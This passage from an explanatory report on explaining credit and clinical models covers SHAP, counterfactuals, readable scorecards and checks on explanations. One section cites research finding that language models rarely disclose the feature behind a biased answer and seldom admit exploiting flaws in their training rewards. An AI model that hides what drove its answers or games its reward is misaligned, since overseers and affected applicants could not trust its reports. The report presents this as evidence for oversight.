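From a counterfactual explanation, the applicant would learn directly that a smaller loan, or £2,000 less card debt, would have been enough. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) points out that the software needs rules for which changes count as small and which inputs can change separately. If she pays off her cards from her savings and the model also uses savings, her predicted risk may fall by less than the lender told her.

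The advice may also be out of date by the time she has followed it. Suppose she takes six months to pay off the £2,000, and in the meantime the lender retrains its model on new loans. The old model would now put her risk at exactly 15%. If the new model is as likely to give a higher figure as a lower one, she has about a 50% chance of another rejection, even if the two models differ only slightly, because the smallest sufficient change leaves no margin for error.

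The margin she needs depends on the noise. Suppose random error in each model's prediction has a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the difference between the two predictions has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. For a 90% chance of approval, she needs a margin of $1.28 \times 1.4 \approx 1.8$ points, so she should pay off about £3,800 instead of £2,000. If the lender had four times as many past loans, the error would halve and £2,900 would be enough. She would need to pay off more if outcomes were noisier, and less if both models were trained on many of the same loans.

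Retraining can also change which of several related inputs a model relies on. Suppose the applicant moves her card debt to a personal loan. Her card use falls, so the old model would approve her. If the new model relies on total debt instead, moving the debt doesn't help her. Even if the old model had approved her, she would have been no more likely to repay.

With some models, the advice could fail even without retraining. When Pratama and Tseng changed the inputs to their model by about 1%, the predicted risk moved by nearly 8 points on average.

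### Can a language model write the explanation?

Few applicants can read a table of SHAP values, so some developers ask a language model to turn the scores into prose. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) cites research in which non-experts who read such accounts summarised the AI's decisions more accurately than people who saw only SHAP plots. More than 90% of the non-experts surveyed also found the accounts convincing, although a convincing account can still be wrong.

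Pratama and Tseng checked one account against the scores behind it. The applicant wanted to borrow $92,000, as much as he or she earned in a year, for a business venture, and the model predicted a 94% chance of default. The researchers averaged SHAP and LIME scores and gave the four largest to a small language model, along with the applicant's details. It wrote a fluent paragraph with several mistakes:

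| Factor | Combined score | Effect on risk in the generated text |
|---|---|---|
| Loan amount | Raises risk (0.33) | Not mentioned |
| Renting a home | Raises risk (0.12) | Raises risk |
| Business venture | Lowers risk (0.07) | Raises risk |
| Income | Lowers risk (0.06) | Raises risk |
| Age | Lowers risk (0.01) | Raises risk |

The language model's text left out the main reason and reversed three others, including age. In one passage, Pratama and Tseng write that all three were among the four factors the model had received, but age wasn't one of the four. Two of the reversals therefore contradicted the instructions directly, while the model made up the reason involving age.

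They suggest two causes, and the more likely one is that the language model fell back on general beliefs about credit, such as that business ventures are risky. They also partly blame unstable attributions, because income raised the predicted risk for about half of applicants and lowered it for the rest. But a perfectly stable model would normally show this too, since a high income should lower the predicted risk and a low one should raise it. The instructions also gave the direction for this particular applicant.

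The audit covers a single case and gives no failure rate. The language model, Microsoft's Phi-2, dates from 2023 and has only 2.7 billion parameters, so the result is little evidence of how often the best models of late 2026 would make such mistakes. It does show that a model can make them despite careful instructions. Pratama and Tseng recommend checking automatically that every factor in the text was on the list, that each direction is right, and that the main factor appears. These checks would have blocked this account, but they can't detect a mistake in the scores.

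### Do current methods fail the financial rules?

In *Current XAI Methods Cannot Satisfy Financial AI Explainability Requirements*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, Guo, Wu and Yiu argue more broadly that no current method can meet regulators' requirements for financial systems built on language models. They call the industry's present practice "regulatory compliance theater".

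Guo and colleagues argue that exact SHAP scores are impossible to compute for a long text, because each extra word or word fragment doubles the work. This is true, but lenders already use approximations for ordinary credit models, so Guo and colleagues would need to show that the approximations are too inaccurate. They also argue that LIME's rankings change between runs, but this applies to ordinary credit models as well.

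Their strongest evidence concerns the reasons that language models give for their own answers. In controlled experiments, only one of 426 explanations for biased answers acknowledged the feature that caused the bias. When models had learned to exploit flaws in how their training rewarded them, they mentioned this less than 2% of the time. A bank that used a language model to reject applicants could not safely give them the model's own explanation in a letter.

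This evidence doesn't apply to a lender that scores applicants with a tree-based model and uses a language model only to write the letter, because the lender can compare the letter with the scores. Guo and colleagues cite a figure that 72% of UK financial firms use AI, but it doesn't show how many let a language model make credit decisions. Because the main financial rules set no measurable standard of accuracy for explanations, proving that any method breaks the rules is hard. Guo and colleagues want either fundamental advances in understanding language models or limits on their use in finance until those advances are made.

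## Is a simpler model the better answer when data are noisy?

A lender could avoid many of the problems with post-hoc explanations by using a model that people can read directly. In noisy fields, such a model may be almost as accurate as a complex one. But it is trained on the same noisy data, so the explanations it provides can still be wrong about borrowers or patients. Some finance researchers also argue that very complex models predict returns best.

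### What is the case against explaining black boxes?

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that courts, hospitals and lenders should use interpretable models instead of explaining black boxes afterwards. If an explanation matched a black box perfectly, people could use it instead of the black box. If it matches for 90% of people, it is wrong for the other 10%, and nobody knows in advance who they are. Even an explanation that matches the black box's predictions may use different inputs. For example, a model that predicts reoffending from age and criminal record can look as if it uses race, because race is correlated with both.

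This argument is strongest against simple models used to approximate a complex one. A counterfactual such as "£3,000 less debt would have been enough" can be exactly true of a black box without describing the rest of it. SHAP scores aren't meant to reproduce the model either, and Rudin would prefer to call such results summaries of predictions.

Rudin also gives practical reasons to prefer a simpler model. COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, doesn't consider how serious the current charge is. A judge who could read the model would know to allow for that separately. COMPAS also needs more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks mistype 1% of them, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error. A model with three rules, based on age and past crimes, predicts reoffending about as well as COMPAS.

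Rudin rejects the idea that accuracy and interpretability must conflict, at least for tables with meaningful columns. On a project to predict electrical failures in New York, different methods performed within 1% of each other on a fixed dataset. Reading the models helped the team find errors in the data, and correcting those errors improved predictions more than changing the method did. Rudin accepts that some important decisions might need a black box, but had not come across such a case.

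### Why would noise favour simple models?

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, offer a technical reason. Rudin is one of the authors. They study the Rashomon ratio, which is the share of all models of a given type that belong to the Rashomon set, and they argue in four steps:

1. **Noise makes measured error more variable.** Suppose a model misclassifies 10% of cases, and random errors then flip 20% of the recorded outcomes. The model now appears wrong 26% of the time. The variance of its error on a single case, $p(1-p)$, rises from 0.09 to 0.19.
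2. **Models then do worse on new data.** With probability at least $1-\delta$, the gap between the true error $L$ and the training error $\hat L$ of every good model is at most
$$\frac{2}{3n}\log\frac{|R|}{\delta} + \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}\log\frac{|R|}{\delta}},$$
where $n$ is the number of cases, $|R|$ the number of good models and $\sigma^2$ the largest error variance among them. If $\sigma^2$ rises from 0.09 to 0.19, the second term grows by almost half.
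3. **The analyst notices and chooses a simpler type of model.** When the researchers added noise to real datasets, cross-validation (repeated testing on held-out cases) selected shallower decision trees.
4. **A larger share of the simpler models are good.** With ten yes/no inputs, there are 40 ways to build a tree that asks one question and 12,960 ways to build a full tree that asks two in a row. The number of good trees would have to grow 324-fold to keep the same share.

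The researchers prove the fourth step for decision trees under two assumptions. Every leaf of a good tree must classify clearly more cases correctly than incorrectly, and some of the inputs must be too poor to make a good model on their own. In all 19 datasets they tested, the ratio also fell as complexity increased. If many models are good, a still simpler one is more likely to be among them. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) gives conditions that guarantee this.

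The second step gives only an upper limit, so it shows that the gap can grow with noise, not that it must. A high ratio is also weak evidence by itself. If the outcome is a fair coin toss, every model is wrong about half the time, so nearly all of them belong to the Rashomon set and none is useful. The testing in the third step shows whether the simpler models predict as well as the complex ones. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) adds the condition that the simpler models can represent the complex ones well enough. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) acknowledges that data with a very small Rashomon set are easy to construct, though most real tabular datasets seem to have a large one.

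A bigger problem for lenders is that the classification results measure error only by whether each prediction is right or wrong. In the earlier example, half the lender's customers have a 2% risk of default and half have a 10% risk. The best yes/no prediction for everyone is "will repay", which is right 94% of the time. By that measure, a model that ignores every input is as good as one that separates the two risk groups perfectly. Semenova and colleagues say it isn't yet clear how to extend their results to other measures of classification error.

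### What does a readable credit model look like?

An additive model gives each input its own effect and adds them up:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_k(x_k),$$

where $p$ is the probability of default. In an ordinary logistic regression, each $f$ is a straight line. In a scorecard, it is a set of steps, with a whole number of points for each band of values. Newer additive models learn a curve for each input from the data, and some add a few effects for pairs of inputs.

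Take a made-up score in which 600 points means odds of default of 1 to 50, and each 20 points lost doubles the odds:

| Input | Applicant | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Starting score | | 600 |
| Missed payments in the last two years | 1 | −30 |
| Share of card limit used | 65% | −20 |
| Length of credit history | 3 years | −10 |
| Total | | 540 |

The applicant has lost 60 points, which doubles the odds three times, to 8 to 50. The risk of default is 14%, compared with 2% at 600 points. If the curve subtracts only 10 points for using 40% of the limit, paying the cards down to that level would raise the score to 550 and lower the predicted risk to 10%. The lender can read this from the curve, but a SHAP score for a black box would not generally show it.

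A monotonic constraint forces an effect to go in one direction only. For example, a lender might require that using more credit never improves the score. Suppose the unconstrained curve takes off 12 points for using none of the limit and nothing for using 10% to 30%. The constrained model would then treat both groups alike, taking off perhaps 3 points if a quarter of the people in the two groups use no credit. This removes real dips as well as those caused by chance. Developers can also put such constraints on boosted trees, but the lender then knows only the direction of each effect and still can't read its size.

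### How much accuracy does a readable model give up?

The cost varies from one dataset to another. These are AUCs from two credit studies and from the 2015 study by Caruana and colleagues, whose additive model included pairs of inputs:

| Data | More readable model | More complex model |
|---|---|---|
| US credit bureau records (Zhao and Cochran) | Logistic regression, 0.865 | Machine learning, 0.883 |
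| Southern European digital lender (Alcarva) | Logistic regression, 0.734 | Neural network, 0.792 |
| Deaths from pneumonia (Caruana and colleagues) | Additive model, 0.858 | Boosted trees, 0.849 |
| Hospital readmission (Caruana and colleagues) | Additive model, 0.783 | Boosted trees, 0.784 |

*Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) reports the largest gap, 0.058, using 20,000 loan applications. That is too large for most lenders to ignore. However, part of it may come from curved effects that an additive model could also learn, so choosing a readable model doesn't necessarily mean accepting the full gap.

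Alcarva also found that the readable model was not automatically fair. Its disparate-impact ratio, which compares a disadvantaged group's rate of favourable decisions with that of other applicants, was 0.67, where 1 means equal rates. The neural network's was worse, at 0.58. A correction during training raised the ratio to 0.84, and the AUC, at 0.765, was still higher than the uncorrected logistic regression's.

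Adding complexity to an already complex model may achieve little. Pratama and Tseng combined five models and raised the AUC by 0.014 over the best single one. At their chosen decision threshold, the combination caught only six more of the 1,422 defaults than a random forest did. A random forest isn't readable either, so this doesn't show that a scorecard would have done as well.

In medicine, a 2019 review by Christodoulou and colleagues covered 71 studies and found no average advantage for machine learning over logistic regression in the comparisons with a low risk of bias. The review is now too old to settle the question, because tabular foundation models, which are trained in advance on millions of artificial tables, have since become strong competitors. In *Nature* in January 2025, Hollmann and colleagues reported that one such model, TabPFN, beat tuned tree-based models on average across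 datasets of up to 10,000 rows. However, people can't work out its predictions by adding up points, as they can with a scorecard. If such a model clearly beats an additive model on a hospital's own patients, the hospital has to choose between better predictions and a model its staff can interpret directly.

Some supervisory advice allows for either a simpler or a more complex model. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose conditions for accepting models that nobody can fully explain. They also summarise international guidance that insurers could use complex models only to challenge and fine-tune traditional ones, or choose a simpler model where explanation tools have limitations.

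### Can a readable model give the wrong reasons?

A scorecard's explanation describes the scorecard exactly, but the scorecard's points are estimates. Suppose the lender above had 500 past borrowers with short credit histories, of whom 20 defaulted. The log-odds of default for this group have a standard error of $\sqrt{1/20 + 1/480} \approx 0.23$, or 6.6 points. The 95% margin of error is about 13 points either way, even before allowing for error in the comparison group. The true effect of a short history could be anywhere from a loss of 23 points to a gain of 3, so a short history listed as a reason in a rejection letter might reflect a chance pattern in the data.

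Correlated inputs widen these margins, as they did for debt and spending. The result on noise and simplicity strengthens this objection. When Semenova and colleagues added noise to 12 datasets, the number of good small trees tended to rise, and the trees' predictions disagreed more on most of the datasets. Noise therefore makes it easier to find a good simple model, but harder to justify choosing it over the others.

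Rudin claims only that people can see how a readable model works, not that the model explains the world. That still helps, because the lender can show an expert each curve with its margin of error, and the expert may recognise a suspicious effect, as doctors did with asthma and pneumonia.

### Do noisy markets reward complex models?

Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2022), in *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*, advise investors to use the largest model they can compute. They assume that returns are an unknown function of known predictors. A model with few terms can approximate this function only roughly, but one with thousands of random transformations of the predictors can come much closer.

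Overfitting is worst when the number of terms, $P$, is about the same as the number of observations, $T$. Only one set of weights then fits the data exactly, and those weights are often extreme. When $P$ is much larger, many sets fit exactly, and the regression uses the one with the smallest weights. Adding terms can make these weights smaller still, so the forecasts become less erratic. The researchers prove that the expected Sharpe ratio keeps rising with $P$, assuming a single asset, a stable relationship, and predictive power spread evenly across the terms on average.

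In their main test, they turned 15 standard predictors of the US stock market into as many as 12,000 terms and fitted the model to only 12 months of returns at a time. The Sharpe ratio was up to about 0.47 higher than that from holding the market. Most of the models had a negative R², but an investor can still profit from forecasts that are far too large if they point in the right direction often enough. The same three researchers report similar results for every asset class they studied in *The Virtue of Complexity Everywhere* (2022). Kelly (2025), in *The Virtue of Complexity*, extends the argument to choosing individual stocks, but says it is "not license to add arbitrary predictors".

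Nagel (2025) shows in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction* that with so little data, the model learns hardly anything from its predictors. Its forecast is a weighted average of the past 12 monthly returns, with more weight on months when the predictors were similar to today's. Predictors such as the dividend yield change slowly, so the most similar months are usually the most recent ones. Trading on the forecast therefore means betting that recent returns will continue, and betting less when the predictors are volatile.

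Nagel wrote down a simple rule that does the same thing. Controlling for this rule removed about two thirds of the model's abnormal return, and the rest was not statistically significant. Nagel then altered the returns so that losses tended to follow gains. The model still traded as if recent returns would continue, and it lost money.

A SHAP chart could be misleading about these forecasts. It would divide each forecast among the 15 predictors, such as the dividend yield and interest rates, but omit most of the past returns behind it, because those returns are training data rather than inputs.

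Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, compared a version of the model with the average return over the previous 12 months. These are the Sharpe ratios:

| Strategy | 1931–1974 | 1975–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the market | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| Bet according to the 12-month average | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| Bet according to the model with 12,000 terms | 0.55 | 0.35 |

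Another test matched returns with predictors from randomly chosen periods, and about two thirds of these scrambled versions had a higher Sharpe ratio than the original. Larger models can improve even when there is nothing to learn, because their forecasts move closer to the average. In a simple case with no signal, the model adds $\sigma^2/(P/T-1)$ to the unavoidable error $\sigma^2$. This added error is $10\sigma^2$ when $P/T$ is 1.1 but only $0.001\sigma^2$ when it is 1,000.

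In *Is Complexity Virtuous?*, Elmore and Strauss (2025) likewise found a 97.5% correlation between a 12-month average of returns and the forecasts of a heavily penalised version, which shrinks its weights strongly towards zero.

Kelly and Malamud (2025), in *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, reply that the challenges have little bearing on their theory or findings. They distinguish a model's nominal complexity from its effective complexity. A model with 12,000 terms can behave like a very small one. When Guo, Huang and colleagues chose the penalty by cross-validation, the model was typically about as flexible as a regression with two or three coefficients.

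The criticisms don't show that a short list of inputs is always better. Laguerre's *Is sophistication a panacea?* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Shen and Xiu that the lasso, which drops most inputs, fails when signals are weak. Ridge regression, which keeps every input but shrinks its weight, can beat a forecast of zero if the penalty is large enough. Laguerre calculates the minimum penalty and finds that the model needs a stronger signal if the relationship changes over time. Portfolios built with this minimum penalty did better than a simple strategy of betting against recent returns.

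*The Virtue of Sparsity in Complexity* (2026) reports that a model using a few selected factors can beat one using all of them. In the paper's main test, with 180 months of data, this happened only with more than 180,000 candidate factors. Even a short list of factors chosen this way may be hard to interpret.

The evidence for simpler models comes mostly from classifying people using tabular data, where each person may want a reason for the result. Studies that favor complex models forecast returns, where an investor can profit from a very weak signal over many months without justifying any single forecast. Nagel's criticism mainly concerns timing the whole market from short histories, and it applies only partly to choosing among stocks, where each month provides many more observations. None of the finance studies tested whether a lender or hospital would gain from a model with thousands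 of terms.

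## How can an explanation be tested before anyone relies on it?

Scorecards and black boxes can both learn chance patterns from noisy data, so explanations drawn from either need testing. The seven checks below detect different faults, and an explanation can pass several and still be wrong.

### 1. Does the model beat a trivial forecast?

People can learn nothing about an outcome from a model that can't predict it, even if SHAP describes the model accurately. An analyst should therefore test the model on later cases, or on cases from another hospital or lender, and compare its predictions with a forecast that ignores the inputs.

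In *Ordinal Clinical Outcome Modeling with Temporal Validation to Support Hospital Capacity Planning*, Sodnomdavaa and Gantumur (2026) used the records of 5,066 patients with acute infectious diseases at a hospital in Mongolia to predict how many levels a patient would improve between admission and discharge, on a four-level scale from mild to critical. They trained models on patients from 2022 and 2023 and tested them on 1,612 patients from 2024.

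Their main model was exactly right for 54.6% of the 2024 patients. Predicting a two-level improvement for everyone would have been exactly right for 62.9%, with a smaller average error (0.38 levels compared with 0.46).

This comparison is a little unfair, because the researchers made the model give extra weight to rare outcomes. The model scored 0.11 (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.16) on a measure of agreement where any constant forecast scores 0 and a perfect forecast scores 1, so it had learned something. A separate model of whether patients improved at all had an AUC of 0.512, close to chance, but that figure is very uncertain because only about ten of the 2024 patients failed to improve. Sodnomdavaa and Gantumur conclude that the model isn't ready for clinical use.

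The measure has to suit the outcome. Accuracy can't show the value of separating the lender's 2% and 10% risk groups, but the average squared error of the predicted probabilities can. That error falls from 0.0564 when everyone's predicted risk is the 6% average to 0.0548 when each group's predicted risk is correct.

This check catches overfitting and patterns that have stopped working, but not harmful patterns that persist, such as the low death rate of pneumonia patients with asthma.

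### 2. Would random outcomes produce the same chart?

SHAP gives scores to inputs even when a model has learned only noise. To find out how large those scores can get, an analyst can destroy the real pattern on purpose:

1. Train the model in the usual way, including the choice of settings. Record each input's average absolute SHAP value on cases held out from training.
2. Shuffle the outcomes among the training cases and leave the inputs alone. The default rate and the correlations between inputs stay the same, but any remaining link between inputs and outcomes is accidental.
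3. Repeat the whole of step 1 on the shuffled data and record the highest score that any input receives.
4. Do this $B$ times, for example 999.
5. For an input with a real score of $A_j$, calculate

$$p_j = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{shuffles whose highest score is at least } A_j\}}{B + 1}.$$

The formula uses the highest score because people who read a SHAP chart look at the top of it. In this invented example, a lender fits a linear regression to 1,000 loans with 20 unrelated inputs, and losses have a standard deviation of £1,000. These are the four inputs with the highest scores:

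| Input | Real score | Shuffles where this input scores as high | Shuffles where any input scores as high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | £90 | under 0.1% | 1% |
| Missed payments | £70 | 0.6% | 10% |
| Time at address | £45 | 7% | 79% |
| Number of store cards | £40 | 11% | 91% |

Only debt clearly stands out. In about four shuffles out of five, at least one useless input scores as high as time at address did in the real data.

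González (2026), in *Benchmarking Machine-Learning Classifiers for Neoantigen Immunogenicity Prediction*, shuffled an input instead of the outcome. The models predicted which of 199 tumour protein fragments would provoke an immune response. One input was the gene each fragment came from. The data included 173 genes, most of which appeared only once or twice. The gene received 69% to 82% of the total SHAP attribution in the five kinds of model that gave each gene its own weight, but at most 4% in tree-based models.

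González then shuffled the gene names among the fragments five times and retrained the models. The shuffled column received as large a share as the real one. Removing the gene column lowered average balanced accuracy (the mean of the accuracy on each class) only from 0.719 to 0.714. A credit file can have similar columns, such as the applicant's employer.

Shuffling catches scores that come from overfitting, but it misses proxies. If a model relies on spending only because spending is correlated with debt, spending can still score far above the noise. A column recorded after the default would pass even more easily. Outcomes that are related over time, such as overlapping annual returns, need to be shuffled in whole blocks of months. Otherwise the noise scores will usually be too low.

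### 3. Do the same reasons come back?

Explanations of credit and patient models often changed when researchers computed them again, so an analyst should measure how much they change. Xiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *RoSHAP*, describe a bootstrap procedure, which repeats an analysis on random resamples of the data. This version adds new reference groups and a count of the top four reasons:

1. From $n$ past borrowers, draw $n$ at random with replacement. The sample will contain about 63% of the borrowers, some of them more than once.
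2. Retrain the model on this sample with a new random seed.
3. Draw a new reference group and compute SHAP scores for the borrowers left out of the sample.
4. Add up the scores under each reason code and rank the codes.
5. Repeat $B$ times. For each reason, report the range that contains the middle 95% of its scores and how often it was in the top four.

A rejection letter has to describe the model the lender actually used, so to check a letter, the lender should skip the first two steps and recompute the scores for that applicant.

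With a separate code for each input, the invented lender's results would be roughly these:

| Input | Score | 95% bootstrap interval | Repeats in the top four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | £90 | £41 to £139 | 95% |
| Missed payments | £70 | £21 to £119 | 75% |
| Time at address | £45 | £4 to £94 | 40% |
| Number of store cards | £40 | £3 to £89 | 30% |

None of the intervals includes zero, but even a useless input would get an interval above zero, because an average absolute score can't be negative. The lender therefore still needs the comparison with shuffled outcomes.

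Xiang and colleagues tested their procedure on 600 simulated cases with 10 real inputs and 990 irrelevant ones. A single SHAP run gave the strongest real input a score of zero. With either 10 or 1,000 bootstrap repeats, 8 of the 10 real inputs ranked in the top 12. The lowest-ranked real input was 85th with 1,000 repeats and 317th with 10, so a few repeats may be enough to find strong inputs but not weak ones.

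Bootstrap intervals are only a rough guide to how accurate an estimate is. *FADO* (2026), which introduces a method for estimating causal effects, reports that estimates with a wider bootstrap spread tended to be less accurate. However, the intervals were not calibrated, so a 95% interval might not contain the right answer 95% of the time. For decision trees, *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) proposes measuring how uncertain the predictions in a tree's leaves can be before the top reasons change.

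Sodnomdavaa and Gantumur also bootstrapped the SHAP rankings of their hospital model. Condition at admission ranked first in every sample. Month of admission and age were always second and third, in varying order, and district of residence was almost always fourth. The rankings for the 2022–2023 patients and the 2024 patients had a correlation of 0.991.

The explanation was unusually stable, but the model barely predicted recovery. Permutation importance was negative for month and age, so shuffling either one improved the predictions. The researchers suggest that correlated inputs or instability may explain this. Condition at admission also had a built-in advantage, because the outcome depends on it by definition. A patient admitted in moderate condition, for example, can improve by only one level. The correlation of 0.991 is also weaker evidence than it looks. SHAP doesn't use outcomes,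 so the same model will give similar rankings for any two groups of patients with similar inputs.

A stable explanation can therefore be stably wrong. When a score has a correct value, its expected squared error is

$$\text{variance} + \text{bias}^2,$$

and repeating the analysis measures only the variance. In the pneumonia data, nearly every large bootstrap sample would make asthma look protective, and adding more patients would only narrow the interval around an answer that is wrong for deciding who needs treatment.

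### 4. Should correlated inputs share a score?

Caraker and colleagues looked at pairs of inputs in the breast cancer data whose order earlier studies had reported as stable. Two of these inputs, the perimeter and area of the largest cell nuclei, have a correlation of 0.98. Across 50 retrained models, they swapped ranks in 48% of comparisons, close to the 50% expected if their order were random.

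Giving such inputs a joint score avoids the problem. In the earlier example, where debt and spending have a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of the sum of their coefficients is less than a quarter of that of the difference. The data can therefore show fairly precisely how much the two matter together, even when it's unclear which matters more.

With SHAP, the analyst should add the scores of related inputs for each person before taking absolute values. If debt adds 3 points to an applicant's risk and spending subtracts 2, the pair adds 1 point, whereas taking absolute values first would give 5. *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (2021) extends permutation importance to groups of inputs. The analyst can shuffle debt and spending together, so that each borrower receives both figures from the same other person. Yang and Liu also recommend grouping inputs in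 cancer records, for instance by combining genes in the same biological pathway.

Grouping inputs prevents arbitrary rankings within a group, but it also hides which of those inputs the model uses. That matters if one of them is a proxy for race or was recorded after the default.

### 5. Do other good models give the same reasons?

An analyst can also keep the data fixed and change the model. Caraker and colleagues train 200 boosted-tree models with random settings and keep those that predict almost as well as the best. From these, they choose up to 30 that rely on different inputs and average their SHAP scores.

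They also calculate a stability index for each input, which is the typical spread of its scores across models divided by its average importance. For example, an input with an average importance of 4 points and a spread of 0.4 has an index of 0.1. Another with an average importance of 3 points and a spread of 2.4 has an index of 0.8, so its place in the ranking depends heavily on which model the lender chose.

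In the simulation with correlations of 0.9, a simpler method, retraining a model 30 times with different seeds and averaging the scores, worked as well as the full procedure. Repeated rankings had a correlation of about 0.98 with either method, compared with 0.96 for the usual practice of explaining one tuned model and 0.94 for a single very large model.

Combining models without comparing them can hide disagreement. *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2026) describes an ensemble trained on heart disease data from the Framingham study. Combining the models made predictions for patients more stable. But the two blood pressure readings were the most important inputs in one model and near the bottom in others.

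This check catches reasons that depend on an arbitrary choice of model, but not chance or harmful patterns that all the models learned from the same records. The lender must also decide how close in accuracy the models have to be. In the debt and spending example, a margin of 0.2 percentage points of R² would admit a model that uses only spending, the wrong input.

### 6. Would the method find a planted signal?

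An analyst can add a known effect to real data and check whether the explanation reveals it. Suppose a lender has 10,000 past loans, including 2,000 to people who had recently moved house, and the default rate was 5% for both movers and non-movers. The analyst picks 40 of the movers' repaid loans at random and relabels them as defaults, which raises the movers' default rate to 7%, then retrains the model. If moving house doesn't rise in the SHAP ranking, the lender shouldn't expect SHAP to reveal other effects of that size.

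Repeating this with weaker effects shows roughly how strong an effect must be for the method to detect it. Relabelling only ten loans would raise the movers' rate to 5.5%. Chance alone often produces a gap that large between groups of this size, so no method could reliably detect the effect.

An analyst can also keep the real inputs but simulate every outcome, so that all the effects are known. *FADO* includes such a test. For time series, *xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026) provides software that generates artificial series with a signal at a known position and scores whether an attribution method highlights it.

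Testing with planted signals exposes methods that are too insensitive or that credit the wrong one of two correlated inputs. But planted effects are usually simpler than real ones. A method that finds the recent movers might still fail on hospital data, where doctors decide who gets treated and tested.

### 7. What if the claim is about borrowers or patients?

A lender needs a test designed to limit false findings before claiming that store cards help predict default. The simplest is to retrain the model without store cards and see whether its errors on new cases increase by more than chance would explain. This catches inputs the model uses but doesn't need, such as the gene in González's data. It misses useful inputs that have a near-duplicate, because removing either one alone barely increases the errors.

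*MinShap* (2026) describes a procedure that adds inputs one at a time in many random orders, retrains the model at each step, and averages the improvement that each input brings. It also gives a way to calculate p-values. With 50 inputs and 100 orders, this requires training about 5,000 models. *Inference on Variable Importance for Treatment Effect Heterogeneity* (2025) develops a formal test of whether an input's Shapley value is zero, for models that estimate who benefits from a treatment.

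*Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations* (2023) describes tests that shuffle an input while preserving its relationship with the other inputs. For example, an analyst could swap debt figures only between people with similar incomes and spending, which avoids most of the unrealistic cases.

Knockoffs, which the statisticians Rina Foygel Barber and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2015, limit the share of false findings. The analyst makes an artificial copy of each input that has the same correlations with the other inputs, without using the outcomes. The model is then trained on the real inputs and the copies together. Let $W_j$ be the importance of input $j$ minus that of its copy. For a useless input, $W_j$ is as likely to be negative as positive, so the number of copies that win by some margin is an estimate of how many useless inputs win by that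 margin. The analyst finds the smallest margin $t$ for which

$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le q,$$

and reports the inputs with $W_j \ge t$. On average, at most a share $q$ of the reported inputs will be false findings. Because of the 1 in the formula, a limit of 10% means reporting either at least ten inputs or none. Knockoffs therefore suit a search through hundreds of genes better than a letter with four reasons.

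The guarantee depends on knowing how the inputs are related, and the standard version assumes that cases are independent, which is doubtful for market data. None of these tests alone can show that an input causes the outcome. Asthma could pass all of them because it did help predict survival in the pneumonia data.

### What would an explanation card add?

Applicants and doctors rarely see the results of such checks. Günther and colleagues proposed in 2026 that each explanation come with an "explanation card" stating what the reader can and can't conclude from it.

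One example uses a decision tree trained on German credit data. An applicant without savings learns that she would get the loan if she saved 100 Deutschmarks. A card accompanying this advice shows that saving more would also work, provided she doesn't open a checking account. Changes to her housing or other loans would make no difference, but a change of job might. Without the card, she could follow the advice, open an account and be rejected again.

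For SHAP, the card relies on the fact that the scores add up to the prediction minus a constant. If each input's score changes by at most $\varepsilon_j$ among people similar to the applicant $x_0$, then for any such person $x$,

$$|f(x) - f(x_0)| \le \varepsilon_1 + \dots + \varepsilon_d,$$

where $d$ is the number of inputs. SHAP scores can therefore be stable only where the model is stable. If two nearly identical applicants have predicted risks 8 points apart, their scores must differ by at least 8 points in total. The reverse doesn't hold, because two scores can change in opposite directions and leave the prediction the same.

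Stable scores can still mislead. In one of the researchers' models of heart disease, the SHAP score for age rose with age among similar patients. But when they raised one patient's age and kept the other inputs fixed, the predicted risk fell, because the scores for those inputs also changed.

The card for doctors charts the SHAP scores of the 50 most similar patients and shows the range of changes in the prediction when each patient's age varies. The doctor can read the chart as roughly the effect of age on the prediction if the range is narrow, but the card carries a warning against this reading if the range is wide. For an additive model, the chart matches the effect exactly.

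These cards describe one trained model. They don't cover what happens after retraining, or whether the model is right about heart disease. Günther and colleagues leave it to future studies to test whether cards prevent misunderstandings. They suggest that cards could help companies comply with Article 13 of the EU's AI Act. Under a 2026 amendment, the Act's requirements for high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products.

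### Who uses these checks, and what do they cost?

There is little public evidence that lenders or hospitals routinely run these checks on explanations, and the rules discussed earlier don't require them to. The examples above come from research, and Sodnomdavaa and Gantumur's model was never used in patient care. Yang and Liu found few formal evaluations of explanations in cancer research and recommend bootstrap intervals for SHAP scores. González knew of no other study in the same field that had compared SHAP scores with a shuffled column.

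Retraining takes most of the computing time. If a model takes ten minutes to train, 999 shuffles take about a week on one computer, 100 bootstrap samples take 17 hours, and 30 near-equal models take five hours. The runs are independent, so ten computers could finish the shuffles in less than a day. In Caraker and colleagues' simulation, the usual procedure took 44 seconds, compared with 140 for their full method and 234 for the 30 retrained models.

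Computing SHAP scores can also be slow. Hwang and colleagues needed about 24 hours on one graphics processor to explain 9,000 credit predictions once, so five runs would take about five days. But that is about ten seconds per prediction, so a lender with a similar model could recompute the reasons for one rejection letter five times in under a minute.

These figures exclude the staff time needed to group the inputs, choose the pass marks and decide what to do when an explanation fails. There is no agreed pass mark for how often a reason should stay in the top four. A US lender whose list of reasons is unstable must still send the applicant accurate reasons.

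## Can proof that a model works replace an explanation of it?

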